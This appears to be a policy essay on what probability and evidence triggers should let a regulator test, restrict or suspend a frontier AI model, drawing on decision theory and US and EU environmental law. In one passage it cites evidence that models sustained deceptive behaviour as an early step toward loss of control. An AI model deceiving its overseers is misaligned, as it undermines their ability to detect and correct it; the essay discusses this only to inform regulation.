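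In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it, and the company cares too little about the harm or captures too much of the gain. They recommend that the regulator cap how far the company may expand in each period, setting the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself and adjusting it as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator, but if it stays below the cap because of what it knows, society does at least as well as the regulator had planned. For AI, this would mean releasing a model to more users in stages instead of choosing once between release and suspension.

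### Objections to the calculation

The formula seems to justify almost any intervention if the possible loss is large enough. At $10 million per death, the extinction of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so a $200 million suspension that averted 80% of the risk would break even at a probability of about 1 in 320 million. Hardly anyone could rule out a probability that small for a new model, or for many other technologies.

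Economists who favour large spending on AI risk do not need probabilities this small to justify it. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that a low probability would still warrant "economically large" action, but his example of a low probability was 1%, about three million times the figure above.

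The best reply is to require evidence before doing the arithmetic. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle, which covers only credible threats. A "plausible" trigger can impose the same limit by requiring evidence of a route to the harm. Without a route, no one can say what share of the harm a suspension would avert, so e is as much of a guess as p. A statute could also set a minimum probability, like the 1 in 100,000 in Britain's instructions for assessing emergencies. Any such minimum is somewhat arbitrary, but a decision that depends on telling 1 in 300 million from 1 in 300 billion is arbitrary too.

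The objection still has some merit, because a threat can be credible even when no one can estimate its probability well. In a lecture on human extinction published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, accepted that expected values are harder to apply when no one can specify the probabilities, but argued that abandoning cost–benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

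Sunstein criticizes precaution for overlooking the benefits it gives up. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that a strong version of the principle forbids everything, since regulation and inaction both create risks. Sunstein (2005) describes many Europeans in the dispute over genetically modified food as stressing that harm is possible, and many Americans as stressing that the likely benefits are greater.

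This is a good objection to counting only the developer's lost revenue as the cost of suspension, but the formula still holds because C should include lost benefits. If the suspended model would have saved 100 lives in the 90 days, C rises by $1 billion to $1.2 billion. The break-even probability for the $100 billion harm rises from 0.25% to 1.5%, and no probability of the $1 billion harm would now justify the suspension. Benefits such as a new drug are as speculative as many of the harms, so a regulator should ask for the same quality of evidence for both.

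The remaining objection is that people can choose the inputs to get the answer they want. A regulator that wants to suspend can assume a $100 billion harm, and a developer that wants to release can assume $1 billion. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence and that governments can misuse precaution for demagogy or protectionism.

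A regulator can limit this by fixing some inputs before a case arises. It could publish a standard value per death, a list of scenarios with a loss for each, and a method for costing a suspension. The parties would then argue mainly about p and e. Companies would still lobby over the published figures, but they would have to do so before knowing which model the figures would affect.

Working with ranges also helps. Suppose the parties agree only that the loss would be between $50 billion and $200 billion and that suspension would cost between $100 million and $400 million. With e at 0.8, the break-even probability is between about 0.06% and 1%. A 3% chance of harm in the period would therefore justify suspension on any of these figures, while a 0.01% chance would be too low on all of them. The parties need to settle the inputs only if p falls within the break-even range.

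Sometimes the regulator doesn't need to know p. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, with no way to assign probabilities within that range. The regulation is worthwhile anywhere in that range because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But he also describes a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or more, in which case the break-even calculation gives no answer.

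## Deciding when no single probability can be defended

The break-even calculation gives a clear answer when every credible estimate lies on the same side of the threshold. For the most serious AI risks, the estimates are often too far apart for that. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%. A regulator faced with both figures still has to act, because allowing a release is also a decision.

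### The precautionary principle as a form with three blanks

The precautionary principle is the best-known answer to this problem. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 gives a stronger version, calling for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect.

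The philosophers Per Sandin (1999) and Neil Manson (2002) analysed such statements as variations on one form. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, presents the form with three blanks: if an activity threatens a certain harm, and the evidence for that threat reaches a certain standard, then apply a certain remedy. One version is "If irreversible harm is possible, ban the activity." A much milder one is "If some scientific evidence points to irreversible harm, use an alternative where feasible." The blanks match three parts of a trigger: the harm that counts, the evidence and the measure. Sandin added a fourth blank for how strongly to recommend the remedy, which in a statute is the choice between "may" and "must".

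Critics object that the precautionary principle is either trivial or incoherent. If it means only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, hardly anyone disagrees. If it requires precaution against every plausible and serious hazard, Sunstein objects that it would also forbid many regulations, because they can create such hazards themselves. Requiring a minimum of evidence does not solve this, because the evidence that a regulation would cause harm may also meet the minimum.

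In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel requires remedies to be proportional, which he judges by consistency and efficiency. Consistency rules out a remedy if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it would also count against it. Efficiency then favours the less costly of the remaining remedies.

Suppose a statute requires the regulator to prevent anything that some evidence suggests will cause 1,000 deaths. Some evidence suggests that the model in the virus example will do so, but hospital trials suggest equally strongly that suspending it would cause 1,000 deaths through missed diagnoses. The statute then applies to the suspension too, so suspending the model is inconsistent. Blocking virology answers for unverified users passes the consistency test if it leaves the diagnoses unaffected. If an automatic filter would work as well and cost less, the regulator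 should choose the filter.

Steel also rules out any decision rule that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse the regulator. But *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves impossibility results that show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Legislators who want to allow such trade-offs should therefore be wary of giving catastrophe absolute priority.

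### When to guard against the worst outcome

Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that the core of the principle is the maximin rule: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule ignores how probable the worst outcome is, so Gardiner limited it to special circumstances. According to Steel and Hopster, the conditions include the following:

- decision-makers have no information about probabilities, or good reason to discount it sharply;
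- the precaution costs very little;
- the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, while any alternative might lead to one;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Hopster points out that the conditions in this list are in tension, because decision-makers who knew nothing about probabilities could not tell which outcomes were realistic. The conditions make sense only if the probabilities are unclear rather than completely unknown. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution that sacrifices little is sure to prevent a catastrophe, many other rules also recommend it, so the case offers little guidance for harder ones.

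Frontier AI rarely meets all the conditions. A demand for documents costs little but prevents no harm by itself. A suspension may prevent considerable harm, but it is expensive, and users may switch to a rival's model. A short hold on publishing a model's weights comes closest to meeting the conditions, since it reliably keeps that model from being downloaded during the hold.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

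For other decisions, the regulator needs a rule that accounts for costs. In the earlier example, a suspension costs $200 million and averts 80% of a $100 billion harm. A second option, restricting the model to vetted users, costs $40 million and averts 50%. The advisers' estimates of the chance of harm without either measure run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, with a middle estimate of 1 in 5,000.

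The table gives the total cost of each option in millions of dollars, including the expected harm that remains. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option at the same probability.

| Option | Cost at 1 in 100,000 | Cost at 1 in 5,000 | Cost at 1 in 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Restrict to vetted users | 41 | 50 | 540 | 140 |
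| Suspend | 200 | 204 | 400 | 199 |

A regulator who trusts the middle estimate should release the model. One who prepares for the highest estimate should suspend it. One who follows the minimax regret rule, which minimizes the largest possible regret, should restrict it.

Hopster favours using the top of the realistic range when the outcome could be catastrophic, and compares relying on a best guess to refusing fire insurance where wildfires are becoming more common. Others have interpreted the precautionary principle as minimax regret. Steel notes that the principle cannot be identical to two contradictory rules. A statute that only tells a regulator to "take a precautionary approach" therefore leaves open whether to suspend or restrict.

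*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. A regulator may be pessimistic because the probabilities are unknown, or it may hold that worse outcomes deserve more weight even when the probabilities are known. Better evidence should make the regulator less cautious if it relies on the first reason, but some of the caution should remain if it relies on the second.

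The results of both the worst-case rule and minimax regret depend on who sits on the panel. If the highest estimate were 1 in 1,000, the worst-case rule would favour restriction and minimax regret would favour release. If another adviser joined and estimated 1 in 10, both would favour suspension. A company or a campaign group could therefore change the decision by getting one adviser appointed or removed.

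Legislators could instead fix how much weight the highest estimate gets, with the rest going to the lowest. In this example, a weight below about 8% leads to release, a weight between 8% and 53% to restriction, and a higher weight to suspension. This amounts to using a single probability, but legislators choose it for its caution and don't claim that it is accurate. Fixing the weight also reduces, but does not eliminate, the effect one extreme adviser can have on the result.

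### Asking experts about evidence as well as probability

Some of the disagreement may come from asking experts only for a probability. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure "Belief" and the higher one "Plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

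An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% for catastrophe and 75% against. Or the expert might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and the remaining 99.6% ignorance. The probability is the same in both cases because the ratio of evidence for and against is 1 to 3. But a regulator could reasonably respond to the second case by ordering tests.

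The difference between ignorance and evidence against catastrophe also affects how to combine opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance in both cases, their combined Belief is 32%, since each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give paradoxical results and that experts may be no better at estimating the strength of evidence than at estimating probabilities. The simpler, practical advice is to assess the strength of the evidence for danger and the evidence against it separately.

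Lohn's "Plausibility" is unsuitable as the definition of a "plausible" trigger because it measures only the absence of evidence against a danger. A danger that nobody has studied would score 100%. A trigger that requires evidence of a credible route to harm is closer to a minimum level of Belief.

### Whether catastrophic tails dominate the calculation

A range of estimates can also hide a problem at its extreme end. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that very unlikely disasters can decide the result of a cost–benefit analysis when the distribution of outcomes has a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities fall only slowly as outcomes get worse. Nobody has observed the most extreme outcomes, so past data cannot show how quickly their probabilities fall, and this uncertainty itself makes the tail fatter.

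Weitzman's rough figures for a doubling of greenhouse gases were a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called them "wildly uncertain". In his model, as outcomes get closer to total ruin, their probability falls too slowly to offset the growing harm. This makes the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption infinite, unless the analyst puts a finite price on the survival of civilisation. The analysis then depends heavily on that price, which may matter more than the discount rate economists usually argue about.

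Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that this "dismal theorem" needs strong assumptions. In his simplified version, the probability density of a very low level of consumption c is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Utility is −c^(1−α), where a larger α (above 1) means stronger aversion to risk. The expected loss, found by multiplying the two and adding up over all low values of c, is finite if α < k + 2. For example, it is finite when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but infinite when α is 3.5 and k is 1. Whether a fat tail produces an infinite expected loss therefore depends on how fat it is and how strongly people dislike risk.

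Nordhaus also thought the infinite case unrealistic. It implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit, but people accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. And the worst outcomes should not affect the choice of policy if no policy could prevent them. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real case where the theorem applied, though he accepted that tails can matter a great deal. *Testing the dismal theorem* later found that two of three common climate models did not support the theorem, that the third supported it under some assumptions, and that a review of published estimates gave it qualified support.

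Nordhaus describes a check that an AI regulator could use. A planner decides how far from a fault to allow building, counting only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best distance soon stops changing, the planner can ignore rarer earthquakes. In the virus example, the regulator could start with a contained outbreak, then add a pandemic, then something worse. If the best measure keeps getting stricter, the decision depends on the minimum probability in the statute, and legislators should know this when they set that minimum. The legal scholar Noam Kolt would go further and give worst-case outcomes greater weight in any cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation.

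### Why a very low estimate may not be reassuring

Developers may respond to such concerns with a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number is only as good as the argument behind it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report's estimate that the risk is one in a billion holds only if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk about the safety of particle physics. The chance of an error in the reasoning must be vastly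 larger than that.

Serious errors occur in high-stakes science. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A safety argument for an American particle collider overlooked the bias that arises because people can only observe a planet that has survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, but the collider had run for five years before anyone noticed the error.

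Suppose a developer's safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe enough, puts the chance that the model is dangerous at one in a million. The regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. The overall chance that the model is dangerous is then about 0.05%. With the $100 billion loss and the test described earlier, that justifies testing but is far below the 1.2% needed for immediate suspension.

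The weak point of this method is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, because there is usually little basis for estimating it. A regulator could inflate it to justify almost anything. To the objection that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the catastrophe, so the two risks cancel out. For real dangers, they recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion, so that one can still hold if another fails, and a separate team that tries to show that the danger is real.

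### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using such probabilities to justify restrictions. A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, a reliable theory or personal judgement. They argue that human extinction from AI has no similar past event and no theory like the physics used for asteroids, so forecasters have only their judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

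A good track record would not show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. They also argue on grounds of legitimacy that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible.

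One reader replied that the risk could be high as well as low, so policies should be helpful in either case. The reader also questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim they left for a later essay.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price notes that decision-makers often have only rough and disputed estimates. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, for example, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. Price also notes that decision-makers cannot avoid choosing when doing nothing is itself an option. The "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues rests on the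 same point.

The disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Price puts it on people who dismiss the risk, because missing a real danger could do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom now. Better forecasts alone would not settle this. But a regulator could accept Price's low bar for demanding information and still require firmer evidence for a ban.

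Developers can also be too confident. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards, or described a process for estimating the remaining risk. Several treated test results as an upper limit on what a model could do, although tests establish only a lower limit. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Steel's rule against paralysis excludes this kind of reasoning.

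Collman and colleagues, who think superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster given current understanding, want developers to publish numbers even if those numbers are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections would apply to such guesses too. But publishing even an inaccurate number can be useful, because the developer has to reveal its assumptions and outsiders can challenge them. Justifying a suspension requires a much more reliable number. The objections are also strongest for extinction. For a narrower danger like the virus, a regulator can test some of the steps and doesn't have to rely on forecasters alone.

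### Telling a plausible danger from an imagined one

Hopster holds that a danger must meet a minimum standard of evidence before its severity can reduce how much more evidence a regulator needs. For example, some people fear that 5G phone networks cause enormous damage to health. Since there seems to be no credible scientific basis for this fear, the size of the alleged damage makes no difference.

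Hopster lists considerations that help to identify a real possibility in climate science. Adapted for AI, they suggest five questions:

1. Is there a mechanism that leads from the model to the harm, and would the proposed measure interrupt it?
2. Do independent kinds of evidence support the steps?
3. How far do qualified experts agree, and what is their agreement based on?
4. Has anything similar happened before?
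5. Does this kind of system often surprise the people who study it?

The virus scenario passes because its mechanism is clear and epidemics and biological attacks have happened before, though nobody has tested the laboratory step. By contrast, in one scenario from the forecasting tournament, an AI cools the planet so that computers will run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity. This describes a mechanism of sorts, but it remains imagined without evidence that an AI would try this or be able to do it.

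Rejecting that story does not rule out loss of control in general. Lohn cites evidence that models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, which supports an early step in some accounts of how people might lose control. Experts still do not know when models would deceive people in practice or how society would respond. A regulator could reasonably investigate on this evidence but require more evidence before suspending a model.

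If a system often surprises its developers, a lack of evidence for a danger is less reassuring. But surprises alone do not make a particular danger plausible, because by that reasoning every danger would be plausible.

The regulator should also specify the harm before judging the evidence. If it changes the scenario partway through, it could treat the same doubt as making harm either more or less plausible. Hopster gives the example of a forecast that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century. Doubts about that forecast are a reason to consider a rise of up to two metres. But if two metres is already the worst realistic case, doubts about the evidence for it make it less plausible. Similarly, doubts about a developer's safety case make a danger from AI more credible, while doubts about the evidence that AI could cause a pandemic make that pandemic less credible.

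The remedy can also depend on the kind of uncertainty. If the evidence is thin because research has only just begun, Hopster suggests that the regulator might favour more research. If the system itself is hard to predict, more research may not help soon, and the regulator will need precautions that don't depend on it.

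## Triggers in environmental regulation

A factory can release a substance for years before anyone knows how much harm it does, so environmental regulators have long had to act on incomplete evidence. American law gives them several probability tests, worded differently for different measures.

| Measure | Statute | What the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must find |
|---|---|---|
| Order tests of a chemical | Toxic Substances Control Act, section 4 | It "may present an unreasonable risk", and too little is known to judge |
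| Restrict a new chemical for lack of information | Same Act, section 5 | Too little is known, or it "may present an unreasonable risk" |
| Let a new chemical onto the market | Same Act, section 5 | It is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" |
| Order a clean-up of waste | Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, section 7003 | The waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" |
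| Set emission standards for new vehicles | Clean Air Act, section 202 | Emissions contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare |

### Testing chemicals and admitting new ones

The U.S. Code's *Testing of chemical substances and mixtures* lets the EPA order tests when a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the main issue before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was how much suspicion "may" requires.

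Manufacturers used the chemical, 2-ethylhexanoic acid, to make metal soaps and other industrial products. The process used up the acid, so consumers were not exposed to it, but about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. EPA had animal studies suggesting that the acid, or chemicals with a similar structure, caused liver damage, cancer and fetal malformations, and it reasoned that workers might get the acid on their skin. The manufacturers disputed the skin exposure with a survey of workers' glove use. They also argued that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more probable than not.

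The court disagreed. To order tests, EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that the acid was toxic enough, and exposure great enough, to create an unreasonable risk. It could infer exposure from the way companies made and used the acid, and it had to rebut the industry's evidence only if that evidence reduced exposure to a theoretical possibility. At the time, EPA could restrict a chemical under the Act only if it found that the chemical "presents or will present" such a risk. The tests were meant to supply the data for that decision, so if EPA had needed the same proof to order them, it would have needed their results first.

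This is close to a "plausible" trigger. In the virus example, the small trial with novices would probably satisfy it. The developer could not defeat an order for tests by pointing out that novices lack laboratory skills, unless it also had evidence that the danger was purely speculative.

But the court upheld EPA's reading partly because judges in 1988 deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. A legislator who wants "may present" to mean "more than theoretical" in an AI statute should therefore define it that way in the text.

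Until 2016 a company could start manufacturing a new chemical once a review period ended, unless EPA had intervened. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, as amended, now requires the company to notify EPA at least 90 days ahead and wait for a finding. If EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company can begin manufacturing. If EPA lacks enough information for a reasoned evaluation, it must prohibit or limit the chemical by order, as far as necessary to protect against such a risk. It must do the same if a chemical will be made in large quantities and many people may be exposed to it, even without any sign that it is toxic. EPA may not consider costs when making these findings.

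The test that uses "likely" here is very demanding for companies, because a lack of evidence counts against them. Under a similar law, the regulator in the virus example would have to restrict the model, because nobody has tested whether novices can carry out the plans. Limiting access to vetted users might be enough, and a ban would not be required.

The drawback is that the regulator's own delay also keeps products off the market. If EPA misses its deadline, it must generally refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. An AI regulator with too few testers could keep many safe models off the market without ever deciding that one was dangerous.

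### How the required probability falls as the harm grows

The word "endanger" goes back to statutes of the early 1970s, and two appeals courts soon had to decide whether it required proof of harm. In *Reserve Mining* (1975), a company was discharging waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to several communities. Under one medical theory, swallowing the fibres caused cancer, but the evidence was inconclusive. The Eighth Circuit held that this "acceptable but unproved medical theory" gave rise to a "reasonable medical concern", and that this was enough even though the court did not find cancer probable. Because the risk was somewhat remote, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop the discharge instead of closing the operation at once.

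The D.C. Circuit developed this reasoning in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act let EPA control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. EPA interpreted this as "a significant risk of harm" and ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The manufacturers wanted proof of actual harm, and Ethyl argued as a fallback that harm must at least be "probable".

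The court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The majority observed that a town threatened by a hurricane is in danger even if the storm misses it. Danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can count as danger, as can a large chance of a lesser one. The majority described the risk needed to justify regulation as "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

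Taken literally, this is the break-even formula with the cost and effectiveness of the measure held constant. The judges did not do this calculation, but they considered how drastic the measure was and noted that EPA, like the court in *Reserve Mining*, had chosen a gradual reduction. A footnote limited the principle by citing an earlier case in which a catastrophic nuclear accident was so improbable that the regulator needed to give it only minimal attention. The court did not say how improbable a disaster has to be before a regulator may neglect it.

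The opinion also deals with several drafting problems that recur in AI regulation, including whether to judge a source of danger alone. Most people got more lead from food than from the air, and the manufacturers wanted EPA to consider only the effect of petrol. The court allowed EPA to consider the cumulative effect, because lead in the blood does the same damage wherever it came from. Section 202 covers emissions that "contribute to" dangerous pollution, and similar words in an AI statute would stop developers from using as a defence that their rivals' models are just as bad. The comparison is imperfect because doses of lead add up, while a second model that gives the same answers as the first may add little to the danger.

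A ban may also lead people to switch to something at least as harmful. Before prohibiting a fuel additive, the EPA had to find that the likely replacement would not endanger the public as much or more. An AI regulator could be required to make the same finding about the model that users would probably switch to.

The position of the probability word matters too. At the time, Section 202 covered emissions "likely to cause or to contribute to" air pollution "which endangers" health. The manufacturers took this to mean that likely dangers were enough under that section. The court pointed out that "likely" described only the link between the emissions and the pollution, and that the pollution itself still had to endanger health. An AI bill that refers to a model "likely to assist an attack that endangers life" will raise the same question of whether "likely" also applies to the danger.

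Elsewhere in the Act, Congress had required proof of an actual "adverse effect". Finding one obliged EPA to set national air quality standards and the states to enforce them, with health taking precedence over cost. The court thought it reasonable to require firmer evidence for such disruptive measures. But in 1977 Congress replaced these wordings with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", so those measures no longer needed proof of actual harm either.

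The waste statute also requires the endangerment to be "imminent." In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a company had cleaned up contaminated land and then sued the previous owners for the cost. The Supreme Court held that waste which no longer poses a danger is not an "imminent" endangerment. The threat must exist now, but its effects may come later. If an AI bill used "imminent" without specifying that the effects may come later, a court might read it as excluding a model whose weights are about to be published but which nobody is expected to misuse for a year.

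### When a risk is large enough to count

These tests don't specify how large a risk must be to justify regulation. The Supreme Court came closest to a number in the *Benzene* case of 1980. The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed no level of a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest feasible limit. The Court struck down the new limit. Four justices reasoned that OSHA first had to show workers faced a significant risk under the old one.

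They said, for example, that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour that contains benzene to be significant. They did not say where the threshold lies between the two.

The examples use different units, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Someone who drinks four glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 100,000 drinks. If each drink carries a one-in-a-billion risk, the lifetime risk is about one in 10,000, a tenth of the risk in the petrol example.

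The justices also required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. This is much easier than showing that *harm* is more likely than not, because a risk of around one in a thousand could count as significant. A "likely" trigger for AI could work the same way. In the virus example, the regulator would have to show that the annual chance of an attack was probably at least one in a thousand. Some of the advisers' estimates are above that figure and others are below it.

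EPA uses lower figures when it cleans up contaminated sites under the Superfund programme. It generally accepts exposures that add between one in a million and one in 10,000 to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. A site where the risk is below one in 10,000 usually needs no action. When EPA does act, it starts from a goal of one in a million but can accept a higher risk within the range if, for example, the stricter goal is technically impractical. EPA thus uses one figure to decide whether to intervene and another to decide how far to reduce the risk. An AI statute could do the same, so that a developer whose model has triggered a measure must do more than bring the risk just under the trigger.

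### The European test: more than a hypothesis

The precautionary principle now appears in many laws and constitutions, according to Gee's *More or less precaution?*. Under the European Commission's 2000 Communication on applying the principle, officials should begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They may act when the evidence is inconclusive but gives reasonable grounds for concern. They should consider costs and benefits, and their measures should be proportionate, consistent with earlier ones and open to revision. The Communication also allows the law to make producers responsible for supplying the missing evidence.

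In *Pfizer* (2002), a court upheld the EU's ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU had banned it for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people, even though its scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban.

The court held that authorities may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, but need not wait for full scientific proof of the danger. They may also depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. Like "plausible", the test therefore concerns evidence and sets no minimum probability.

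### The greenhouse gas finding

A regulator can meet a trigger and later lose the power it gained. In 2009, two years after the Supreme Court decided *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the agency found that greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to pollution that endangers health and welfare. According to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA finalized the repeal of that finding and of all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles on 12 February 2026.

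The repeal took effect on 20 April. States, industry groups and health and environmental organisations challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. Some environmental groups asked the D.C. Circuit to wait 90 days before seeking proposals for a briefing schedule, so that EPA could reconsider. In mid-August the court had not yet scheduled written arguments on the merits, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of climate policy. In September the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a campaign group, still listed the litigation as pending.

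According to Mondaq's *The future of climate change regulation and litigation*, EPA holds that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. If EPA is right, the probability of harm doesn't affect whether it can regulate them. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) examines whether EPA's arguments conflict with the 2007 decision.

Legislators can reduce the risk of a similar dispute over AI by naming the dangers they have in mind, including unfamiliar ones such as loss of control. They should also be careful about making many rules depend on one finding. The vehicle standards ended along with the 2009 finding, and Harvard EELP expects the rules for power plants and oil and gas facilities to end too, because they rest on similar findings.

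### How often early action was a false alarm

Critics of precaution argue that weak triggers lead regulators to act against many dangers that are not real. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm.

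To confirm a false alarm, they required two things. A regulator must have taken measures against the suspected risk, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence must also have shown, with at least "high confidence" (67–95% on a scale the IPCC once used), that the activity did not pose that risk. Their list of cases divides as follows:

| Hansen and Tickner's classification | Cases |
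|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 |

The list includes pollution from taconite, the iron ore at issue in *Reserve Mining*. Hansen and Tickner did not count it as a false alarm, because they judged that the critics had defined the risk too narrowly.

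The four confirmed cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation, extra planting of maize in 1971 against a blight that did less damage than expected, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. The flu programme began after 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a planned cost of $135 million, but no pandemic followed. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a rare neurological disease, which was several times more common among the vaccinated.

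Acting on a false alarm may still have been sensible given the evidence available. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of a similar loss, the programme broke even at about a 7% probability of a pandemic. Its final cost, including lawsuits over side effects, was roughly $220 million, which raises the break-even probability to about 11%. Many experts at the time thought a pandemic was more likely than that.

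The decision looks worse when compared with a cheaper option. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, and some members privately thought that distributing the stored vaccine would take too long.

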